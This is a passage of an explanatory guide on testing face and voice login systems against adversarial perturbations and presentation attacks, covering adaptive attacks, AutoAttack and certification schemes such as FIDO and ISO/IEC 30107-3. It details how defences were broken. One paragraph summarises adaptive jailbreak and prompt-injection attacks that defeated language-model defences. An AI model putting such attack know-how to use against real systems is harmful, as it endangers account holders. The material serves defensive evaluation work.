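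More noise would give a larger radius, but the matcher then has to recognise people through the noise. A σ of 0.25 already corresponds to 64 grey levels. The speaker recognition study had to fine-tune its classifier to cope with the noise. Estimating the probabilities also takes time, because showing with 99.9% confidence that p₁ is at least 0.99 would require nearly 700 noisy copies of a single sample, all giving the same answer. If the system can't show that p₁ is at least 0.5, it can't prove any radius.

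Randomized smoothing was designed for classifiers, and researchers dispute that it carries over easily to embeddings. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) argues that speaker systems that compare embeddings are unsuitable because they return a label without a probability, so its experiments use an ordinary classifier that predicts the speaker's gender. This obstacle doesn't seem decisive, because the method needs only a label for each noisy copy of the input. A login system could treat "accept" and "reject" as its two classes and count how often each occurs. At least one face matcher, by Paik and colleagues, also has a proven limit below which perturbations can't change its decision.

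Such a proof shows that a decision is stable under small changes to the image, but the decision can still be wrong. If the system rejects an impostor's photo with a radius of 0.58, no change to that photo smaller than 0.58 will get the impostor in, but the attacker can start from a different image. A good deepfake of the customer may be close to her real photos, and if the system accepts one of those photos with a radius of 0.58, it will also accept any deepfake within that distance.

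The relevant figure for resistance to impersonation is therefore the share of impostor samples that the system provably rejects, at a stated radius and with the noise switched on. The share of genuine customers with a proven radius doesn't measure this. The impostor figure also doesn't cover the joint attack on both components, and it leaves out PAD unless the vendor has a separate proof for it.

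Developers who apply randomized smoothing to audio can add the noise to the sound wave or to the features computed from it. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) found that the two choices give different guarantees. A radius for features can be large without limiting what an attacker can do to the recording, and processing after the noise can change the size of a perturbation by orders of magnitude.

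Volume adjustment also affects how much protection a proof offers. If a proof covers changes up to a radius of 0.02 after the system has amplified a recording tenfold, an attacker who alters the original recording only has to exceed 0.002 to get outside it. The researchers recommend reporting where the developer adds the noise, how the system adjusts the volume, what processing follows, and how large the radius is compared with the signal. Without those details, a buyer can't compare the radii of two voice products or tell whether either covers a change that a caller could make.

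## What must a test against an adaptive attacker contain?

Few products come with a proof of robustness, so most claims of resistance rest on failed attacks. Those failures are stronger evidence if the attackers knew the defence they faced. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the finished defence and designs an attack for it. A test without an adaptive attack shows only that the product stops attacks developed for other systems.

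### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

Many laboratories run the same altered photos, recordings or attack programs against every product. This takes little effort and works well for comparing versions of a product, as with RobFace. But a claim of resistance covers every attack within its threat model, so a single success disproves it. Repeated failures of the same attacks can't establish the claim, because it also covers attacks nobody has tried.

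*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. In an extreme, invented example, a vendor could store the 1,000 altered photos from a public test and have its product reject exactly those. The product would get a perfect score, but an attacker could get the same photos accepted by changing one pixel in each. Few vendors would cheat this openly, but training on published attacks, or adding a step that happens to disrupt them, can have much the same effect. Defensive distillation had this effect by accident.

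A larger or more random test set can still miss failures that an attacker could find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide for people who test defences, gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

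### How defences have fared

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. All nine had been reported to be robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, held up as well as their developers had said.

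One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. This turns a smooth scale into steps, which have no useful gradient. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, tested the network with an attack they had designed, and reported that it labelled 80% of attacked photos correctly. Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as if the steps were a smooth ramp, and their attack reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker.

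Another of the seven defences was random resizing and padding, the kind that seemed to offer the best trade-off in RobFR. Its developers' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They considered attacking over many more of the random choices but dismissed this as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues did it by averaging the gradient over random choices at each step, and accuracy fell to zero.

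By 2020, nearly all developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues took 13 recent defences from leading conferences and still got around every one. The table shows five of them, with the share of altered images that each system handled correctly:

| Defence | Developers' test | Better adaptive attack | Problem with the developers' attack |
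|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer | 50% | 0.2% | It followed a gradient that was useful only over tiny distances |
| Several networks trained to differ | 48% | 0% | Its steps were too small and too few |
| Deleting random pixels and rebuilding the image | 35% | 15% | It didn't average over the random choices |
| A separate detector for each class | 30% | 11% | It tried to fool every detector, when fooling one was enough |
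| Mixing the image with random others | 57% | 44% | It averaged failed perturbations instead of gradients |

The results show that competent people who tried to break their own defences, and published how they did it, usually stopped too early. A vendor's internal test deserves at least as much suspicion as theirs. The results don't measure how often face or voice products fail, because the defences were research prototypes and Tramèr and colleagues didn't believe that any deployed system relied on them.

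Detectors have done no better, which matters for presentation attack detection (PAD). One detector among the 13 looked for images about which the classifier was unusually confident or unusually unsure, because standard attacks produce such images. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made images whose logits resembled those of an ordinary photo. After they also adjusted for the detector's random noise, their attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They recommended that developers show that an attacker who knows about the detector can't evade it, not only that it detects existing attacks.

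The same mistake has since reappeared in research on language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, or to stop instructions hidden in a document from hijacking the model. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, typically from fixed lists of prompts or generic attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and for one the rate rose from 2% to 96%. On a selected group of tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in a public competition collectively succeeded at all of them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind had a similar experience with its own model, where many defences that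 did well on a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to the attack.

Adversarial training is still the main exception. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists it among the image defences that have withstood adaptive attacks, with the limits already described.

### The evaluation guide and AutoAttack

Carlini and colleagues begin their guide with the threat model. They then say that testers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, attack the complete defence, and change the attack's objective to suit it. They consider resisting an attacker who doesn't know about the defence a bare minimum.

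The guide also has rules for choosing attacks. Testers should use attacks that work in different ways, because running several close variants of projected gradient descent (PGD) adds little. They shouldn't rely on the attack that the developer used in training, as Wu and colleagues did when testing their voice countermeasures. They should tune each attack's settings to the defence. If they invent an attack, they should first check that it breaks a system known to be weak, because otherwise they can't tell whether it later fails because the defence is strong or because the attack is faulty.

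The guide includes a long checklist, but Carlini and colleagues warn against following it mechanically. They expect some useless defences would pass every item, and note that some of the strongest defences don't. A vendor that hands over a completed checklist has therefore shown very little. The buyer needs to know which attacks the testers thought might break this product and what happened when they tried them.

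Tuning an attack takes skill, so Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, developed AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It combines two improved versions of PGD, another white-box attack, FAB, and Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 queries per image. They ran it on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10%.

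One of the PGD versions is also built to avoid the problem that stalled attacks on defensive distillation. In its basic form, for an image that the classifier still labels correctly, it tries to reduce this ratio to below zero:

(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits in order. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, the ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. If a defence makes every logit 100 times larger, the ratio is 200/400, which is still 0.5, so the attack doesn't stall.

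Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as still a popular benchmark. But Tramèr and colleagues completely broke two defences against which AutoAttack only partly succeeded. For that reason, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, described in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known accuracy figure.

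AutoAttack also needs changes before it can test a biometric login. Tramèr and colleagues note that testers can't apply it directly to defences that detect and reject attacks, which is what PAD does. The ratio above needs at least three classes, and the targeted version that AutoAttack uses needs four. A PAD network often has two, and a face matcher that compares embeddings has none. If a vendor reports an AutoAttack result for a face login, the buyer should ask which component the testers attacked and how they adapted the program.

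### Warning signs of a faulty test

A low success rate can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack didn't work properly. Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if the attack worked properly. Athalye and colleagues list the first five signs below, and the guide and Tramèr and colleagues add the others:

| Warning sign | Why it suggests a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | An attacker with full access can also run every black-box attack, so full access can't be a disadvantage |
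| Success doesn't rise when testers allow larger changes | The larger limit still allows every smaller change |
| Some attacks fail even with no limit on the change | The attacker could replace the whole input with a genuine sample of the target |
| One large step beats many small ones | The longer search should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck |
| Random changes succeed where computed ones fail | The computed attack should find such inputs more easily than chance does |
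| Doubling the number of steps raises success | The testers stopped the search too early |
| An attack designed for the defence does no better than one that ignores it | The testers probably adapted it badly |
| The attack fails with the defence switched off | The attack itself doesn't work |

A reader can sometimes find these signs in a developer's own results. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% against attack images computed on a different network. The attack with less access to the model lowered accuracy more, so the white-box figure had to be too high.

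The network ensemble in the earlier table shows how much the number of steps can matter. Making the steps three times as large cut its accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 cut accuracy to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Further steps made no difference, but repeating the attack from new starting points and adding a different kind of attack cut accuracy to zero. A tester who stopped earlier would have reported robustness the ensemble didn't have.

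Tramèr and colleagues found a mistake in a test of a defence for speech recognition software. The defence was meant to detect recordings altered to make the software write down the attacker's words. It compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript. The developers' own adaptive attack sometimes failed even with unlimited distortion, which revealed the mistake because such an attack should always succeed. A corrected attack succeeded every time, with a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a system without the defence.

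For a login, the maximum attack success rate is slightly below 100%. An attacker who could change a video without limit could turn it into a genuine video of the customer, which the system would accept as often as it accepts honest users. If a product rejects 7% of honest logins, it should accept about 93% of unlimited attacks.

A test with none of these signs can still be faulty. For example, black-box attacks often fail against products that make random choices, so they may not do better than a white-box attack even when the white-box attack is working poorly.

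### A protocol for face and voice logins

These rules come mostly from research on image classifiers, so a laboratory has to adapt them. It should start by freezing the product, including its thresholds. If the vendor changes anything in response to the results, the testers need to design new attacks for the changed version.

**Attack the whole decision.** A sample usually has to clear two thresholds, and the testers can calculate how far it is above or below each:

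match margin = similarity score − match threshold

PAD margin = PAD score − PAD threshold

The attack should try to raise the smaller of the two margins above zero. Maximising their sum instead can favour a sample that the login rejects. Suppose one fake has margins of +0.30 and −0.05, and another has +0.02 and +0.01. The first has the higher total, but the login rejects it and accepts the second. A similar error explains the fourth row of the table of defences, where the developers' attack wasted effort on detectors that it didn't need to fool. If the product also checks image quality, that check needs a margin too.

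**Testers need the model and a description of the defence.** They should receive the trained networks, the thresholds, the steps that crop, align or compress the sample, and a simple way to run the complete system on one input. Without these, they may spend most of their time rebuilding the product. Carlini and colleagues report that recreating defences took five times as long as attacking them in the 2018 study. A written description isn't enough because the code may not match it. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code of one defence left out a standard part of the method it was supposed to use.

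**Optimise over capture variation.** The testers should look for a fake, x′, that does well on average across the conditions it may meet:

maximise over x′: the average over captures t of [ the smaller margin of t(x′) ].

Here t stands for one set of conditions, such as a camera angle, a codec, or a random choice that the product makes. The testers should draw new conditions at each step and measure success on conditions they didn't use in the search. The developers of random resizing and padding optimised their attack over a small fixed group of patterns, and it worked poorly on other patterns. For physical attacks, the final measurement needs real objects in front of a real camera.

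The test should also include **transfer and query attacks**, which can succeed when the white-box attack fails. For a transfer attack, the testers should use the most similar model they can get, ideally the vendor's network without its defence. Transfer attacks can't replace white-box ones. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best usually succeed less than half the time, so their failure is weak evidence that the product stops half of all attacks. Query attacks may need more than 100,000 tries per sample, so the testers should run them on a laboratory copy without attempt limits, then try the finished fake on the real product.

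**The test should include hard cases.** Most randomly paired volunteers look nothing alike, but an attacker can choose a victim they resemble, or one whose reference photo is blurred. Testers should include such pairs and report their results separately from those for random pairs, because an average over both would hide the difference. To cover an attacker who would accept any account, testers should also try each fake against many victims.

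**A test should count an account as broken if any attack works.** Suppose three attacks each break 20 of 100 accounts. The number of vulnerable accounts is 20 if they all break the same ones and 60 if they each break different ones. Reporting only the best attack gives 20% in both cases. The combined figure can overstate the danger to a single account, because an attacker may not know which attack will work and may run out of attempts. Testers should therefore also choose one attack in advance and count how many new accounts it unlocks within the product's limits.

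If a product makes random choices, testers should also submit impostors' unaltered samples as many times as the product allows and report how many are accepted. Tramèr and colleagues found a classifier that mislabelled the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting it repeatedly.

A buyer needs to know how many days the testers had, how many queries they made, what equipment they used, and whether their success rate was still rising when they stopped. The report should also describe the attacks that failed and the testers' best explanation of why. An attack that takes a day of computing is still practical, because an attacker can rent the computers. The testers must run honest users through the same version of the system at the same thresholds and report how often it rejects them.

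### An invented evaluation

The numbers in this example are invented. A vendor claims that its face login resists adversarial perturbations. The product randomly crops each video frame before comparing it, and uses PAD. A laboratory recruits 200 pairs of people, with one person in each pair playing the attacker and the other the victim, and injects altered videos of the attackers. The vendor's claim doesn't depend on blocking injection, so the laboratory switches off the product's injection protection.

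The laboratory first uses a fixed set of perturbations computed on a public face model. The login accepts four of the 200 attackers, or 2%. The testers then spend 15 days on adaptive attacks:

| Attack | Attackers accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 4 | 2% |
| Standard white-box attack on the matcher | 6 | 3% |
| Transfer attack from a similar model | 18 | 9% |
| White-box attack, averaged over random crops | 24 | 12% |
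| The same, also targeting PAD | 70 | 35% |
| The same, with twice as many steps | 82 | 41% |
| The same, with four times as many steps | 83 | 41.5% |

The transfer attack does better than the standard white-box attack, which is a warning sign that the white-box attack isn't working properly. The testers find that the gradient for one random crop is of little use for the next, and they fix this by averaging gradients over many crops. The attack now fools the matcher for 150 pairs, but PAD stops most of those fakes, so the testers target both components. Doubling the steps still helps, but doubling them again adds only one success, so they stop.

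The transfer attack also broke three pairs that the final attack missed, and a query attack broke six more. At least one attack broke 92 of the 200 pairs, or 46%. As a check, the testers injected genuine videos of the victims. The login accepted 188 of them, or 94%, which matches its 6% rejection rate for honest users in normal use. It accepted none of the attackers' unaltered videos.

Finally, the testers try the last attack in the table on 100 new pairs, with the product's ten-attempt limit switched on. They unlock 34 accounts. The vendor could truthfully say that its product stopped 98% of a published set of attacks, but not that it resists adversarial perturbations.

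Suppose the vendor then trains its network on the 83 successful videos, and the new version accepts only one of them. Those videos are now a fixed set of attacks, so the result doesn't show that the product is any safer. The testers would have to attack the new version from the beginning.

### Is white-box access unrealistic?

A vendor may reasonably object that a white-box success rate isn't a break-in rate because real attackers don't have its model, especially if the model runs on a server. The 41.5% in the example applies to an attacker who has the vendor's files, and someone without them would probably do worse.

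It is a weaker objection to the test itself. Security engineers normally assume that attackers know how a system works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle, because designs leak and people can reverse-engineer software. If the matcher or PAD runs in an app, the attacker has a copy on their phone, however well the vendor has protected it. Many networks also start from public models, and attackers can rent some commercial matchers to practise on.

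A white-box test also covers attackers with less access, since they should fail if an attacker with full access does. The reverse isn't true. When a black-box test finds nothing, the product may be strong, or the testers may have needed more time.

A test can keep some secrets from the attacker. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker shouldn't be able to work it out by querying the system. A new random phrase for each login meets both conditions, so the testers should know how the product chooses phrases but not which one comes next. A trained face matcher doesn't meet the first condition, because if it leaked, the vendor would have to train another and recompute every customer's stored embedding.

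A vendor can make a narrower claim, such as that its product resists attackers who see only "accepted" or "try again". The test should then give attackers only that access, since breaking the product with full access wouldn't disprove the claim. But Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should at least assume the attacker knows the network's architecture and training method and can submit queries. If the vendor worries about leaks, the testers can work on its premises. They can report the white-box and black-box results side by side to show a bank how much protection it would lose if somebody stole the model.

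## What do presentation attack certificates measure, and what do they leave out?

Few buyers can arrange a white-box test, so many rely on a certificate from an independent laboratory. The best-known certificates for face and voice products cover presentation attack detection (PAD). The laboratory makes a set of fakes, such as printed photos and paper masks, presents them to the product and counts how many get through. A certificate is good evidence that a product stops most fakes of the kinds in the test. None of the main schemes appears to require testers to compute adversarial perturbations, so a certificate isn't evidence about those attacks.

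### Three error rates

The usual basis for these tests is Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). This part, numbered 30107-3, covers testing and reporting. A laboratory can use it to test the PAD component alone, PAD together with the capture equipment, or the full system. The main error rates are:

APCER = attacks of one species that PAD classifies as genuine / all attacks of that species

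BPCER = genuine presentations that PAD classifies as attacks / all genuine presentations

IAPAR = impostor attacks of one species that the full system accepts / all impostor attacks of that species

A species is a class of fakes that testers make the same way from different people's faces or voices. APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate, and IAPAR for impostor attack presentation accept rate.

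Suppose a laboratory makes one paper mask of each of 15 people and presents each mask ten times. PAD passes 30 of the 150 presentations as live, and the comparator matches six of those 30 to the person the mask depicts. The APCER is 30/150, or 20%, and the IAPAR is 6/150, or 4%. If a login has to pass both checks, the IAPAR can't be higher than the APCER for the same attacks.

These masks fooled the whole system 4% of the time, and the vendor would probably prefer to advertise that figure. But most of the protection beyond PAD came from the masks' poor likeness to the victims. An attacker with better masks might get in up to 20% of the time, or more often if they were also harder for PAD to detect. A buyer should therefore ask how often the fakes got past PAD as well as how often they fooled the whole system, or ask for evidence that the fakes matched their victims when PAD was switched off.

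Neither rate means much without the error rate for honest users. The 2023 edition of the standard added a measure that sums the success rate of impostor attacks and the false reject rate at the same threshold. Lower scores are better, and a system that either rejects everyone or accepts everyone scores 100%.

### Why an average over all fakes can mislead

ISO/IEC gives an example of two systems that each face ten species of fake. The first catches every fake from nine species and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% of the attacks overall. The second catches 85% of each species. An attacker who discovers the tenth species can get past the first system every time, despite its better average. ISO/IEC therefore has testers rate each species separately.

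Those separate rates apply only to the species in the test. A laboratory can measure a false match rate (FMR) on a representative sample of people, but it can't draw a representative sample of all the fakes that somebody might make. For fingerprints, ISO/IEC estimates that existing materials could easily produce tens of thousands of species. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results wouldn't apply to new materials.

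Results also depend on the tester. ISO/IEC warns that the tester's experience can change success rates dramatically, and that a second laboratory may not be able to reproduce the first one's figures. A 3% success rate for a species proves that the attack can work, but a more practised tester might succeed much more often.

The standard, like the rest of its series, covers only presentation attacks, and it excludes overall security and vulnerability assessment. A laboratory could therefore follow it correctly and report excellent results for an app that accepts any video from a virtual webcam.

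### "Level 2" is not part of the standard

Some vendors advertise "ISO 30107-3 Level 1" or "Level 2", but these levels come from laboratories' own schemes, not the standard. ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to measure and report errors but sets no pass levels, so a laboratory could follow it correctly and report that half the attacks succeeded. In its own scheme, the laboratory decides what fakes to make, how long its testers may spend on them and how many successes to allow. "Level 2" therefore can't be interpreted without the name of the scheme and its rules.

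### What the FIDO Alliance tests

The FIDO Alliance specifies a testing procedure and pass levels. It has one programme for the biometric part of an authenticator, such as a phone or security key, and another for remote face verification, which compares a selfie with the portrait on an identity document. Both programmes use version 4.1 of the Alliance's requirements, from January 2025, which its *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists as active.

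FIDO sorts attacks into three levels of difficulty:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day | Up to a week | More than a week |
| Attacker's skill | Layperson | Proficient | Expert |
| Examples for faces | Printed photo, photo on a screen, simple deepfake made from one photo | Paper mask, video on a screen, simple deepfake made from several photos or a video | Silicone or ceramic mask, 3D-printed face, sophisticated deepfake |
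| Examples for voices | Recording of any words | Recording of the right phrase, simple synthetic voice | Sophisticated synthetic voice |
| Species in the test | 6 | 8 | None |

The laboratory makes one fake of each species for each of 15 people, and presents each fake ten times. That gives 14 × 15 × 10 = 2,100 attacks, or 150 per species. It tests the full system at thresholds that the vendor has fixed in advance. These are the highest success rates that a product can have and still pass:

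| Certificate | Each species | All species together |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticator, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% (22 of 150) | No limit |
| Authenticator, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% (10 of 150) | No limit |
| Remote face verification, Levels 1 and 2 | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) |

Without the overall limit, a product could accept ten fakes of every species, 140 in total, and still pass the remote test.

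For remote face verification, Level 2 has the same PAD limits as Level 1, so a Level 2 certificate is no better as evidence that the product stops masks or photos. The levels differ in the accuracy tests, where impostors use their own unaltered faces. The highest false accept rate allowed is 1% at Level 1 and about 1 in 3,000 at Level 2. For authenticators, BioLevel 2 has a stricter PAD limit than BioLevel 1. The table and the text of the requirements give different false accept limits for BioLevels 1+ and 2, so a buyer should ask which limit the laboratory applied.

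A species' success rate also doesn't show how many accounts an attacker could open. Suppose a laboratory tries paper masks of 15 people ten times each, and the product accepts ten of the 150 attempts, just within the 7% limit. All ten successes could come from one person's mask, which would mean that one account opened on every try and the other 14 never did. Or ten people's masks could each have worked once, which would mean that ten of the 15 accounts opened within ten tries. The laboratory switches off the product's limit on attempts during the test, so a buyer needs the results for each person to work out what that limit would have prevented.

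FIDO Alliance rules count a fake that gets no response from the product as a failed attack. If 50 of 150 masks get no response and the product accepts nine of the other 100, the attack success rate is 6%, and the product passes. Leaving out the 50 would raise the rate to 9%, and the product would fail. FIDO's method is reasonable because an attacker whose mask gets no response hasn't got in. But the success rate could be higher if a different camera or better lighting made the product respond to those masks.

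### How demanding is the FIDO test?

Two FIDO Alliance rules make the test harder to pass. The laboratory must check that its fakes are good enough, for instance by showing that they match their victims on a system without PAD. This reduces the risk that a product passes because the testers made poor fakes. The laboratory must also tailor four of the eight Level B species to the product's technology, so the test isn't identical for every vendor.

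But the laboratory also has to give the vendor its recipes, procedures and materials "well in advance of testing". This lets the vendor train its PAD on the same kinds of fakes, including the tailored species, so the result is weaker evidence of how the PAD handles fakes the vendor hasn't seen.

Fourteen species may also be less varied than a buyer might expect. Photos printed on a different printer model count as a new species, as do photos shown on a different phone or tablet model. The six Level A species could, in principle, be photos from three printers and three screens. FIDO staff have to approve the selection, which should prevent the worst cases, but a buyer can't tell how broad the test was without the list of species used.

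The largest gap is Level C, which laboratories don't test. FIDO says its test focuses on attacks that need minimal expertise. It would not cover the 3D-printed face coverings that got past four commercial PAD services, silicone masks, or the most convincing deepfakes. FIDO expects to move attacks to lower levels as they become easier. It added deepfake videos to Levels A and B in 2023, so an older certificate may not cover deepfakes at all.

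Older certificates may also have been issued under looser limits. A 2018 draft allowed an IAPAR of up to 50% for some species, as long as most species stayed below 20%. FIDO reduced the limit to 7% in 2020 and added the 15% level for authenticators in 2021.

FIDO's example attacks on voice products all involve someone playing a sound or speaking into a microphone, so a pass isn't evidence that a product resists a caller who feeds a synthetic voice straight into the phone line. In the remote programme, the laboratory checks only the vendor's documentation of its protections against injected faces.

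### What NIST requires

The US government rules by Temoshok and colleagues require PAD for face recognition, but only recommend that a test show an IAPAR below 7%. A vendor that says its face login "meets NIST requirements" may therefore have PAD but no test result below 7%, so the buyer should ask for the result.

The limits of ten failures before delays and 100 in total apply only to systems with adequate PAD. Without it, the limits are five and 50. The higher limits are reasonable if PAD stops most fakes, but a determined attacker still has a good chance when the IAPAR is just below 7%. If each try succeeds 6.9% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is about 51%.

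That makes the required second factor very important, because the attacker also needs the victim's phone or security key. NIST designed its limits for logins that have a second factor, so a bank that uses the same face product without one can't rely on those limits to make its login safe.

The accuracy rules also require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group, including groups by sex and skin tone where these affect performance, but the PAD rules have no matching requirement for the IAPAR. The FIDO Alliance offers an optional test of differences between groups, but it covers only how often the system rejects honest users. A product could therefore pass under either set of rules even if its PAD missed many more masks of people with one skin tone than another, and a test with 15 people would be unlikely to reveal this.

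A voice product can hold a FIDO certificate and still be unusable for US government logins, because NIST bans voice comparison. For testing presentation attack detection, Temoshok and colleagues recommend the error rates in ISO/IEC 30107-3 together with a formal security evaluation method, such as ISO/IEC 19989.

### Rating the attacker's effort

Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (ISO/IEC 19989-3, 2020) sets out how to evaluate presentation attack detection (PAD) under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products. Evaluators first test whether PAD works as the vendor describes, using minimum test sizes and maximum error rates. They then look for vulnerabilities by trying variations of the fakes, and rate how much effort a successful attack takes.

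This rating is called the attack potential. The FIDO Alliance lists six factors that a European project, BEAT, proposed for biometric systems:

- the time the attack takes
- the attacker's expertise
- the attacker's knowledge of the product, from public information to closely guarded secrets
- how easily the attacker can get access to the product
- the equipment
- how easily the attacker can get a copy of the victim's face, voice or other trait

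Evaluators score these factors once for working out the attack and again for carrying it out. An expert might spend a month finding a mask material that fools a product, and then an amateur with the recipe could make a working mask in a day. A single score would hide how dangerous the attack becomes once somebody publishes the recipe.

FIDO's three levels simplify this system. They don't score the two phases separately. They also leave out the attacker's knowledge of the product and access to it, because FIDO assumes that an attacker can easily buy the product but has only public information about it.

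Suppose an amateur makes a paper mask in a day, and it fools a face login in 12 of 150 attempts (8%). An expert spends three weeks making a silicone mask, which works in 90 of 150 attempts (60%). The login would fail the stricter FIDO test because of the paper mask. If the vendor improved its PAD enough to stop two more of the paper mask attempts, the login would pass, and the laboratory would never try the silicone mask. Evaluators using ISO/IEC 19989-3 could try both masks, but would then have to decide whether an attacker the product is supposed to resist could obtain three weeks of an expert's time. A bank that approves large transfers by face might need to resist such an attacker, while a gym that uses faces to open its door might not.

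A Common Criteria certificate is therefore informative only if the buyer knows what attack potential the product was supposed to resist. The result also depends more on the evaluators' skill, since they choose how to vary the fakes. ISO/IEC 19989-3 covers only products that use one type of biometric trait at a time, so it doesn't apply to a login that combines face and voice scores.

*Requirements for biometric products* (2026), a newer specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), combines a list of tests with effort ratings. It covers face biometrics and took effect in July 2026. The tests in its final draft cover photos, videos, cheap and advanced masks, make-up, injected data and morphing, which blends two people's faces into one enrolment photo. The laboratory also rates the effort an attack takes by calculating the minimum attack potential.

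The tests vary with the type of product. In the draft, the profile for digital identity wallets included make-up and injection attacks, but the profile for standalone PAD systems included neither. Two products tested under the same specification may therefore have faced different attacks, so a buyer should check which profile the laboratory used.

### Does any scheme test adversarial perturbations?

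None of these schemes appears to require testers to compute perturbations or have access to the product's trained networks, though some would permit such a test.

Glasses printed with a computed pattern are a presentation attack, so a laboratory that follows ISO/IEC 30107-3 could treat them as a species, but the standard doesn't require it to. The FIDO Alliance doesn't include computed patterns among its examples of face or voice attacks. A laboratory might be able to propose them as one of the tailored Level B species, since a proficient tester could compute a pattern on a public face model and print it within a week. The test would still cover only attackers who compute the pattern on another model and rely on it working against the product too, because FIDO assumes that attackers have only public knowledge of it.

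The biometric rules by Temoshok and colleagues don't mention perturbations, and the draft by CEN lists no test named after them. An injection test could include a perturbed video, but a laboratory can also run the test with only ordinary deepfakes.

Of these certifications, a Common Criteria evaluation leaves the most room for testing adversarial perturbations. According to a passage of ISO/IEC 19989-1 quoted by the FIDO Alliance, attacks that change the sample after capture fall under ISO/IEC 19989-2, which covers recognition performance, if they exploit the matcher's behavior, for instance through "algorithm weaknesses". Adversarial perturbations fit this description well. At the higher levels of the Common Criteria, vendors also give evaluators some of the product's source code. But that code doesn't necessarily include the trained networks, and evaluators may not have the expertise to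 attack them. The buyer would need to check the evaluation report to see whether they tried.

A vendor that cites a presentation attack detection (PAD) certificate as proof of adversarial robustness is claiming something the test probably didn't examine. A product could pass every FIDO test without being tested against an attack computed to fool both the matcher and the PAD system.

### The case for simple tests

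Simple tests still have advantages over expert attacks. Schuckers (2025), an editor of the FIDO requirements, describes the problem as the lack of an "ecosystem" of certified biometric products. Buyers need results from similar tests to compare products, and one team's expert attack on one product is hard to compare with another team's attack on a different product. FIDO staff therefore check that the species are roughly equivalent across laboratories. These checks can't remove all the variation that ISO/IEC warns about, but two FIDO results should be easier to compare than two results from testers who each invented their own attacks.

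The cost of the fixed test is also fairly predictable, because a laboratory knows in advance that it needs 15 people and 210 fakes, whereas nobody knows how long an adaptive attack will take. A small vendor is more likely to be able to afford the fixed test and to repeat it when the product changes. The attacks it covers are worth testing because almost anyone can show a photo on a phone. If a product can't stop that, there is little point in paying specialists to attack it for 15 days.

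Independent testing also reduces the need to trust the vendor's figures. In Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues that weak identity checks at enrolment create "a big back door for attackers". The article reports that certification involves at least 10,000 test verifications, but the procedure requires only 2,100 attacks. Most of the rest are presumably attempts by honest users and comparisons between strangers.

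These are good arguments for requiring a certificate before considering a product, but weaker ones for requiring nothing more. Fixed recipes and easy attacks help make the test cheap and repeatable, but they also make it unlike an attack by someone who has studied the product.

A certificate may also understate how well a product did. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limits so that they don't fail by chance, and a product certified at 7% may have accepted no fakes. The laboratory records the actual rate for each species in its report, but it can share the report only with the vendor and FIDO, so a buyer has to get those figures from the vendor.

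## How is resistance to injected video and audio tested?

A presentation attack certificate doesn't cover injected samples, and testing for them is new. Europe's first specification came out in November 2024, and the international standard is still a draft. Both divide an injection attack into the method of getting data into the stream and the false sample that has to pass the system's checks. A product can be strong against one and weak against the other, so a buyer has to know which the laboratory tested.

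### The injection method and the false sample

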